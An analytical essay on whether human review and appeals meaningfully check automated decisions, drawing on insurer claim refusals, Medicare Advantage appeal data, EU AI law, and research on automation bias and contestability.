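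In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US health insurer Cigna was refusing claims in bulk. A system called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the stated diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former company doctors said that they signed without opening the patient's file.

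Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that sped up payments to doctors and used no artificial intelligence. It also said the checks took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anybody care. A patient who has already had a test can't be refused it, but may still have to pay for it.

Cigna's doctors may have had full authority and access to every file, but they could not use either in an average of 1.2 seconds. If Cigna is right that the mismatches were straightforward, reading the file would rarely have changed the result, and the doctor's signature added little protection because little was needed. But the doctor's part was then a formality, since nobody could identify the exceptions in that time.

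Each case describes review at only one point in time, so neither shows that it got worse. The cases came to light because of determined drivers and leaked documents, so they can't show how common such review is.

### Do people catch the errors?

Reviewers with enough information, authority and time can disagree with the system, but they may do so in the wrong cases. Of the 41 documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for meaningful involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research contradicts this assumption.

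Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system. It commonly leads people to fail to act because the system gave no warning, or to follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong, and it affects experts as well as novices. People also override good advice. In the studies that Green cites, algorithmic advice often made people's predictions more accurate, but they typically misjudged when to depart from it.

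Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 90 of the 900 correct ones, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 150 (60 + 90). An inspector who judged review by the number of changes would still rate this review highly, because the reviewer changed 130 decisions.

In general, let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

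e × h > (1 − e) × f.

If the software gets 10% of decisions wrong and the reviewer corrects 40% of those errors, the reviewer can spoil at most 4.4% of the correct decisions before doing more harm than good. If the software improves so that only 2% of its decisions are wrong, and the reviewer still corrects 40% of them, the limit falls to about 0.8%. A reviewer who was useful with poor software can therefore do more harm than good with better software, without becoming less skilled.

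The formula counts all errors equally, which may be the wrong way to judge an insurer. If clinicians review only refusals, a spoiled decision makes the insurer pay for care it didn't owe, while a corrected one gets a patient care they need. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the reviewer in the first example prevents 200 units of harm and causes 90.

Experiments from 2025 mostly support Green's pessimism. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't professional recruiters and no real job was at stake,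 but they could read the CVs themselves and were free to disagree with the recommendations.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, describes an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In follow-up interviews, some said they put their company's interests before avoiding discrimination. This suggests that reviewers may know what they could do and still not regard it as their job.

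Medical training didn't protect against bad advice either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed each case with a suggestion from a chatbot. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received only correct suggestions. Because both groups got suggestions, the study doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone.

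### Where review helped

The main counter-example in Green's survey comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a score predicting whether the child will be removed from home within two years. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. The study is more relevant to safeguards than most of the experiments because it took place in a real office rather than a laboratory, but it covers only one office.

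In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges deciding on bail received a computer-generated risk assessment for some arrested people, chosen at random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessments didn't significantly improve the judges' decisions, but that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made. Replacing these judges with the software, or pressing them to agree with it, would probably have reduced accuracy.

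*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, helps to reconcile these results. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 of a standard deviation. Combining the two tended to help where people did better than the AI on their own, and to hurt where the AI did better.

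This implies that review works best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A clinician who phones the nursing home may learn of the infection or the bereavement, but one who rereads the data the software used will probably predict less accurately than the software. However, these experiments compare average accuracy, and people may value review for other reasons, such as having somebody listen to them and take responsibility.

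Most of these studies last for a single session, so they also provide little evidence about whether reviewers' skills decline over time. Green cites older research on automation which found that people's skills can deteriorate when machines take over part of their work. If clinicians stop estimating lengths of stay themselves, they may become worse at recognising a bad estimate. Review could then weaken over several years even at an insurer that never tried to evade it, but testing this would require following the same reviewers for that long.

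Green also concludes that human oversight can do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. If the bus driver loses three weeks of care, the insurer can blame the clinician who signed, and the supplier can say its software only gave advice. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. The evidence justifies asking for that proof, but not removing reviewers from systems already in use, since that might leave the same faulty software with nobody to correct even its obvious mistakes.

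### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closer than Article 22 to describing meaningful review. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions cover information and authority fairly well. They cover time only if "support" includes it, and they don't set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

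No operator has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the European Parliament gave final approval to postponing them, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

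Article 22 remains in force unchanged, but the European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's wording. The new article would list the conditions under which operators may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. These conditions are the three existing exceptions, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to replacing a prohibition with a permission.

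The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted part of this. Its explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but moves the point about necessity into a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read the law. A Council draft from June also has this recital. The two versions may differ less than they appear to, because both would make it easier to justify automation under a contract.

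A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, and the two will then negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

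Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute think the Commission's proposal would have let Uber argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a person could have done the job. Uber would then have had less need to show that its reviewers influenced decisions. The proposal would also let companies refuse some requests for personal data made for another purpose, such as an employment dispute. Drivers had used such requests to learn how Uber's systems affected them, and without the data it is hard to discover that a review was nominal.

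One argument for the change is that an operator that openly automates a decision under the contract exception must still provide human intervention on request, whereas one that hides automation behind a token reviewer can deny having this duty. The Commission's text replaces only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leaves the duty in place. Suppose a platform wrongly deactivates 50 drivers. Token review of every case would correct none of these mistakes. If the platform automated openly and one in ten of the drivers asked for a proper review, it would correct up to five. Real review of every case, with reviewers who catch 40% of the errors, would correct 20. Green points out that review on request leaves it to people to act after the harm is done, and that many have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so.

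## Appeals that few people make

An appeal protects only the people who make one. Unusually detailed figures on how many people appeal are available for Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, and more than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare does. An insurer that spends less on care generally keeps more of the money.

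### Prior authorisation and the appeal ladder

Prior authorisation means the insurer has to approve care in advance. Suppose a patient who has had a stroke is ready to leave hospital but can't yet manage at home. The hospital asks the insurer to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or physiotherapy. The insurer or its contractor checks the request against Medicare's coverage rules and approves or refuses it. The patient often waits in hospital for the decision.

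The average Medicare payment in 2023 was $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay and $24,000 for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the American health research organisation KFF. Insurers argue that somebody has to check requests for this care. Their trade group, AHIP, points to an estimate that traditional Medicare, which rarely uses prior authorisation, paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*).

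After a refusal, the patient, or a doctor acting for the patient, first appeals to the insurer. If the insurer upholds the refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient needn't file anything more for that review. Later appeals go to an administrative law judge, then an appeals council and finally a federal court.

The bus driver's case would follow a different route because the insurer had approved the nursing home and then stopped paying. Patients in that position get a separate notice and can appeal directly to an outside body. The main recent figures cover only requests for admission. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a summary by an association of care providers, notes that nursing facilities also have to file an average of two to four further requests per stay for payment to continue.

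### One month of refusals

In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two studies of decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024. These insurers cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing facility care. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions. With the appeal rates that KFF reports, the results per 1,000 requests are roughly as follows:

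| Type of care | Refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Refusals nobody appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 120 | 22 | 20 | 98 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 540 | 167 | 72 | 373 |
| Long-term care hospital | 650 | 234 | 84 | 416 |

The news article *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports about 13,500 refusals, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals for nursing facilities. Nobody appealed the other 11,000 or so refusals. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer, received 42% of the appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7% of them. The other insurers together reversed about 91%, so UnitedHealth alone doesn't account for the high overall rate.

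Families and hospitals are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't infer from the appealed refusals that 95% of the unappealed ones were wrong too. The table fits this explanation. For types of care where people appealed more often, they won a smaller share of their appeals, and reversals came to between 13% and 17% of all refusals for each type. But the table covers only three types of care, and they have different admission rules, so it can't settle the matter.

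If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of nursing-facility refusals that were wrongful was 17% if none of the unappealed refusals was wrong and 99% if all of them were. The appeal records are compatible with anything in between. The Inspector General concluded only that the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed".

An earlier study, HHS OIG (2022), sampled refusals directly instead of relying on appeals. Coding experts examined case files, and physicians examined some of the medical records, to see whether insurers had refused requests that met Medicare's rules. According to a summary by APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association, 13% of the prior authorisation refusals were errors, based on a sample of 250 from 15 large insurers. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't use or had asked for unnecessary documents,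 while others had simply made mistakes.

The 13% can't be applied to nursing facilities either. It would give about 16 wrongful refusals out of 120, fewer than the 20 that insurers reversed. Sampling error could account for part of the difference, since a sample of 250 has a margin of roughly four percentage points each way. The earlier study also covered all kinds of care, and insurers may make more mistakes about nursing facilities than about scans or surgery. Insurers may also have reversed some refusals that were correct.

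### Why an insurer might reverse a correct refusal

According to Patrick Connole's account of its response, the trade group AHIP complained that the Inspector General hadn't separated clinical refusals from administrative ones, and said that insurers often reverse a refusal because the provider has supplied information missing from the first request. If so, the original decision was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. But the patient still needed the care, and a phone call to the provider might have produced the missing information without an appeal. The Inspector General plans to review a sample of case files, which should show how common this is.

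KFF suggests that Medicare's star ratings are another reason. Medicare publishes these ratings of insurers' plans and pays bonuses to plans with high ratings. If an insurer upholds a refusal and the independent reviewer then disagrees, the ruling counts against the plan's rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore find it cheaper to grant them than to risk an adverse ruling.

In an invented example, the care costs $16,000 and the insurer thinks the independent reviewer has a 90% chance of siding with the patient. Fighting on would save the insurer $1,600 on average, so it should give in if an adverse ruling would cost it more than about $1,800 in lost bonuses. If the refusal was sound and the reviewer has only a 20% chance of siding with the patient, the insurer should give in only if an adverse ruling would cost it more than $64,000. The rating therefore gives insurers a much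 stronger reason to abandon bad refusals than good ones.

The rating also can't easily explain the differences between types of care. Appeals about rehabilitation hospitals go to the same kind of independent reviewer, yet insurers reversed only 43% of those refusals, with individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. Insurers have more reason to fight these appeals because rehabilitation costs more, but it costs only 50% more. KFF suggests the rating only as a possible explanation and has no direct evidence of insurers' motives.

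If KFF is right even in part, the overturn rate has become a poor measure of how often insurers are wrong, because plans are rated on it. The rating was meant to reward plans whose refusals stand up to independent review. A plan can score well by refusing fewer sound requests, or by refusing as before and reversing the refusal whenever someone appeals. In the second case, the independent reviewer sees hardly any of the plan's weak refusals.

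### UnitedHealthcare's refusals and the appeal emails

UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 1.4% of requests for nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022. These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The report drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for all care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all services together rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so anyone who looked only at the published overall rate would have missed the change.

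During those years, UnitedHealthcare handed these decisions to naviHealth, a contractor that its parent company had bought in 2020. It was also testing software, and minutes of a 2021 committee meeting record that one automated approval model led to faster reviews and more refusals in a test. Staff attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, and the software did not refuse anybody itself. The minutes describe a check on why refusals had risen, but the Senate staff could not tell from such documents how many refusals were medically wrong.

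These figures come closer than most to the before-and-after evidence needed to show that safeguards have declined. Refusals rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, even though patients had the same right of appeal in both years. The increase doesn't prove that protection declined, because the insurer might have been approving unnecessary stays in 2019 and checking more carefully by 2022. A fall in medical need is an unlikely explanation, since the Senate staff found no sign that members had become healthier.

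The most direct evidence about predicting appeals comes from internal emails. In December 2022, a group of UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how naviHealth might use AI and machine learning. A manager described the group's aim as "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. One idea was to collect better clinical information at the start, and another was to use appeal data to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them sooner. At a follow-up meeting in January 2023, the group noted the high number of appeals and reversals. It left for later the question of whether machine learning could flag likely appeals, explain what drove them and suggest how to "change the outcome of the appeal".

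A charitable reading is that the group wanted fewer mistakes. Appeals were its best record of wrong decisions, and studying reversed decisions is good practice. The Senate staff suggested, less charitably, that the company may have focused on refusals likely to be appealed rather than on wrongful refusals in general.

The two plans would affect patients very differently but might produce similar statistics. In the table, people appealed 22 of the 120 nursing-facility refusals. If the insurer had predicted those appeals and approved the 22 requests at the outset, it would have been left with 98 refusals, no appeals and no reversals. A regulator might see this as a great improvement, though the other 98 patients would have gained nothing. If the insurer had instead tried to correct its mistakes, it would also have approved some of the 98, but nobody outside the company would know how many it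 should have approved.

The difficulty would remain even with better intentions, because a model trained on appeals learns only about the kinds of cases that people appeal. The emails are about plans, and don't show that UnitedHealthcare built the model, or that it refused anyone because it expected them not to appeal.

The last phrase, about changing the outcome of the appeal, could also mean writing refusals that are harder to overturn. Humana did something similar in 2019, when it revised its reviewers' templates and a senior doctor there wrote that the new wording would help "to uphold a denial on appeal". Fuller reasons are also more useful to the patient, so the change isn't necessarily sinister. Whether it was an improvement depends on whether reviewers examined each patient's case more carefully or only learned which sentences to include.

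Insurers can also build software that assumes past refusals were right. CVS tested a model that would approve hospital and nursing admissions automatically, and counted an approval as a "mistake" if CVS staff thought the request should have been refused. On nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, a setting with a 2.1% rate of such mistakes cost over $8 million more in care than one with a 1.5% rate. If staff had wrongly refused a patient, the test would have penalised the model for approving that patient. CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for nursing facilities.

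### The company's replies and the lawsuit

UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, did not decide who was admitted to a nursing facility, and that a company presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps staff and families plan care. NaviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care, but only its medical directors, who number about 122, can refuse it.

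The doctors' workload looks manageable, at least for admissions. HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of all nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, which comes to about 7,700 refusals in June 2024. That is around three per working day for each of the 122 doctors. Even if they also reviewed many requests that they approved, and decisions to end stays, they should have had far longer per case than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent. Yet insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. Lack of time is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and the doctors' information or incentives are worth examining.

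In July 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for its appeal records since 2023 (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). They also asked how many patients won an appeal against the end of their nursing care and then received another notice ending it. An insurer could wear patients down with repeated notices while obeying every ruling. The senators' figures for nursing facilities don't support their claim that the problem has "if anything, intensified" since 2022. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate barely changed, from 12.6% for 2022 to 12.9% for the single month of June 2024. The company has since announced cuts to prior authorisation, including in May 2026 an end to it for 30% of the services that had required it. The figures are too old to show any effect of these cuts.

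A lawsuit against UnitedHealth may produce better evidence. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken a leg and an ankle, filed it with other patients in November 2023. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026) writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also traces two widely quoted figures to the complaint: a "90% error rate" for nH Predict and an appeal rate of only 0.2% of patients. The first figure is actually the share of appealed refusals that were reversed.

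The 90%, like the 95% above, leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. The 0.2% is far below the 18% that the Inspector General found for nursing-facility admissions, and below the rate of about 12% that Potter gives for all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023. People may appeal less often when an insurer ends a stay than when it refuses to start one, but the 0.2% shouldn't be applied to Medicare Advantage as a whole.

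Patients normally have to use up their appeals before they can sue over Medicare benefits. Snowbeck reports in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* that the judge waived this requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile. Federal law blocked several claims, and those that remain concern a promise in UnitedHealthcare's documents that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions. The patients therefore have to show that software took over the doctors' role and left their review nominal, rather than that each refusal was medically wrong.

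The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and who oversees it, and on how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care. The company wanted to exclude anything from before July 2019, when it started using the tool, but the court ordered many of the records from 2017 onward because a change in practice could be evidence. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code. Under the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed on behalf of all affected members, and a trial could start in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

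### Who appeals, and why most people don't

A patient waiting to leave hospital has several reasons not to appeal. LeadingAge reports that appeals took six days on average from request to decision, and 17% took ten days or more. Many members pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital, and a longer stay brings a risk of infections and falls. Going home with a visiting nurse may seem better even to someone who would have won the appeal. Other patients may assume that a refusal letter is final or that the insurer's doctors know best.

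In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide such obstacles into three kinds: learning what one is entitled to, doing what the rules require, and the stress of dealing with the organisation. All three are worst for people who are ill. Somebody recovering from a stroke may have to read a letter about coverage criteria, find the right form and argue with an insurer within a few days.

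Whether a patient's case is appealed therefore depends largely on who else will act. A hospital has a financial interest in freeing the bed and may have staff who know the procedure, and a nursing facility wants the patient's business. The Inspector General's figures combine appeals by patients with appeals by providers, so they don't show how many patients appealed on their own, and they don't include appellants' income or education. The surveys of complaining customers that Furth-Matzkin collected suggest that people who appeal are better educated and better off than those who don't, but a hospital that appeals for all its patients could even out the difference.

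Insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from long-term nursing home residents, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some insurers thought these residents could return to their usual home and receive occasional nursing there, while others doubted that people with severe cognitive impairments could take part in daily therapy. These reasons may be medically sound in some cases, but the people they describe would find it especially hard to appeal without help.

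### An extra step before the tribunal

Until 2013, people in Britain who were refused a disability or unemployment benefit could generally appeal straight to an independent tribunal. The Department for Work and Pensions then made appeals harder by introducing mandatory reconsideration, which requires claimants to ask the department to review its decision before they can appeal. Claimants who are still unhappy have to file a separate appeal.

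The reform had a sensible purpose, since an official who rereads the file and phones the claimant can correct a simple mistake in weeks, while a tribunal may take months. But each extra step also gives people another chance to drop out. Suppose the department wrongly refuses 100 people, 50 of them are willing to appeal, and the tribunal decides for 70% of those it hears. Without the extra step, 35 people get their benefit. With it, the department might correct 10 of the 50 cases, and half of the remaining 40 claimants might give up. The tribunal would then decide for 14 of the other 20. In total, 24 people would get their benefit, 10 of them sooner, but that is 11 fewer than without the extra step.

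The number of social security appeals fell from about 500,000 in 2012–13 to little more than 100,000 in 2014–15. The new reconsideration step can't account for the whole drop, because delays in medical assessments meant the department was also making fewer of the decisions that people most often appeal. Over the following years, the share of hearings that claimants won rose from around four in ten to more than six in ten. If reconsideration had been catching most of the mistakes, the cases that reached the tribunal would probably have been weaker and claimants would have won less often. The rise might instead mean that only claimants with strong cases persevered, or that assessments for a new disability benefit were often poor.

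The department's target casts doubt on the first explanation for the drop, that reconsideration was correcting mistakes. In 2017 the department disclosed that it had expected staff to uphold 80% of original decisions at reconsideration, and that they had upheld 87.5% the previous year. A reviewer with such a target has a reason to refuse a good case once the month's quota of corrections is used up. The department later dropped the target. In 2020 the High Court ruled that the department could not make certain sick claimants go through reconsideration before appealing, because during reconsideration they went without a benefit they would have received during an appeal.

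Medicare Advantage avoids part of this problem by automatically sending upheld refusals to the independent reviewer, so a patient who has appealed once doesn't have to file a second appeal. Most people, however, drop out before filing anything.

### Appeals written by AI

Writing a good appeal used to take hours or require a lawyer. Since about 2024, services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable have used AI to draft one in minutes. A patient uploads the refusal letter and some medical records, and the software produces a letter that cites the plan's rules and relevant studies. A general chatbot can do much the same.

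It isn't known whether software that writes appeals has led patients to contest more refusals. The Inspector General's figures come from June 2024, when few patients used such software, and they don't show who or what wrote each appeal. KFF reports that Medicare's administrators expect to require detailed data on refusals starting in 2027, with results some years later. Claimable has advertised that more than 80% of its appeals succeed, but insurers also reversed more than 80% of all appealed Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023. A fair test would offer the software to a random half of refused patients and count how many in each half appealed and won.

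The software removes only one of the obstacles. A patient still has to know that an appeal is possible, obtain the records and be willing to wait. People who look for an AI tool have already decided to do something, so many of them might have appealed without it. The effect could be much larger if hospitals used the software, because a hospital could appeal every doubtful refusal without asking each patient to take the lead. In nursing-facility cases, doubling the share of refusals that are appealed, from 18% to 36%, would add about 22 appeals per 1,000 requests. Even if the new cases were weaker and only 43% succeeded, as in rehabilitation hospitals, nine or ten more patients would get care.

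More appeals might lead insurers to refuse less often, but without a penalty for reversals, the incentive is weak. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses $16,000 of care, and each appeal has a 95% chance of success and costs $500 to handle. By the earlier formula, the insurer gains about $13,200 on average if 18% of patients appeal, $10,300 if 36% do and $300 if everyone does. UnitedHealth's figures are consistent with this, since it reversed nearly every appealed nursing-facility refusal and continued to refuse about one request in eight.

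An insurer can also use AI to answer the letters. That would lower its handling costs and might speed up decisions, but two programs could end up exchanging letters while nobody looks at the patient. The senators' letter cites an article by Michelle Mello and colleagues in *Health Affairs* whose title refers to an "AI arms race" in these reviews. Insurers could also respond less visibly, for example by asking for more documents or writing refusals that anticipate the software's usual arguments.

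Easier appeals could also help by making appellants harder to predict. If almost anyone might send a competent letter, age and education would be less useful for predicting who will object, and an insurer facing a penalty would have to be careful with everybody again. This depends on the tools being widely adopted. If only some hospitals use them, an insurer can learn which hospitals appeal and take more care with their patients, while patients at other hospitals will be no better protected than before.

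## Whether a successful challenge corrects the system

When a patient wins an appeal, the insurer pays for that patient's care but may keep making the same mistake about other patients. Suppose the bus driver's insurer assumes that patients have help at home if an old enrolment form names a spouse, but 500 of this year's patients have been widowed since filling it in. If 50 of them appeal and win, the insurer corrects 50 decisions and leaves 450 wrong. If it stops relying on the form, it corrects all 500, and next year's patients won't have to appeal.

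Contestability is a person's practical ability to have a decision about them re-examined and changed. A challenge may correct only that decision, or it may also correct the rule that produced it. Because few people appeal, most people harmed by a bad rule depend on someone else's challenge to change it.

### What a challenger needs to know

Contestability differs from recourse, which means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future without changing the past one. A lender offers recourse when it advises a refused applicant to pay off a credit card and apply again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative, because the applicant assumes the decision was sound. A challenge is adversarial, because the applicant thinks the lender made a mistake and the lender may prefer that nobody find it.

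Researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations both for challenging a decision and for getting a better result next time. These explanations tell people what would have changed the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. Huang and Grote doubt that they help much with a challenge, because many such statements are true of any one refusal and the operator chooses which to give. They discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder who failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Suppose an employer had truthfully told Behm that more work experience would have got him an interview. That might have helped with his next application, but he would not have learned that a better test score would also have got him one.

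An operator also can't easily hand over every relevant statement. Being white or being a man might not have changed an applicant's result on its own, even though being both would have. Anyone checking for discrimination therefore has to test combinations of characteristics. Three suspect characteristics make seven combinations, and ten make 1,023.

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. But a right to a review is of little use if the reviewer just repeats the original check.

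Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what should make an operator, by its own standards, reverse a decision. They prove that common kinds of explanation are not enough, even when combined with sound intuitions. Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant who earns $30,000 but would have approved an otherwise identical person who earns $30,100. If two such similar people deserve the same answer, the software is wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be approving the higher earner. The applicant has found an error "somewhere" nearby, as one could with most models, but has not shown that the refusal was wrong.

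They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- Wrong data: the lender recorded a debt that the applicant had already repaid, and the software approves the loan once the record is right.
- Overlooked facts: the software had no field for something decisive, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- Disagreement between equally good models: suppose the lender could have trained 100 models that predict repayment equally well, and 70 would refuse this applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever answer the applicant's data really support, at least 30 of the models get it wrong. A lender that picked one of them at random had at least a 30% chance of picking one that was wrong about this applicant.

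Such evidence does not always reveal a fault in the rule. A wrongly recorded debt could be one clerk's mistake, but a missing field or disagreement between models probably affects other applicants too. Even then, the lender can approve that applicant as an exception and leave its software unchanged.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the operator wants correct decisions, as a lender usually does, because it loses business by turning away people who would have repaid. They leave open what happens when the operator's interests conflict with those of the person affected by the decision, as when an insurer saves money by wrongly refusing a claim.

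### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can break down. For a refused loan, they might look like this:

1. No reasons: the lender doesn't say why it refused.
2. Reasons without evidence: the lender blames a high debt-to-income ratio, but the applicant can't check the figures or test whether a correction would change the result.
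3. Evidence without a forum: the applicant can prove the mistake but has nowhere to take the proof.
4. A forum without standards: reviewers can uphold the refusal for any reason they like.
5. Standards without remedies: the lender admits the mistake and doesn't update the record.

Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on missing reasons and neglect missing evidence. To test this, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system worked. Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had at least partial access, or 93%, and one of the 11 in which they had none. Among cases with access, they won about 94% of the time whether the operator had explained itself in detail or not at all.

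Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers with a strong case may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding makes this problem worse, because Stewart counted a borderline case as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which people with good cases usually can. Stewart also did all the coding alone, and the paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of cases without access that had ended.

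The figures are even weaker evidence of whether systems improved. Stewart counted any settlement of $50,000 or more as a success, so a case could count even if the operator paid one challenger and kept its system. The system did change in the one case that succeeded without access, but because of a public outcry and pressure from legislators. California's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits on suspicion of fraud, and it reversed this in 2021.

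### What European law lets people find out

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. That decision was final, but the court that had to enforce it was unsure what the firm had to disclose, and asked the EU's Court of Justice.

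The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over only the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

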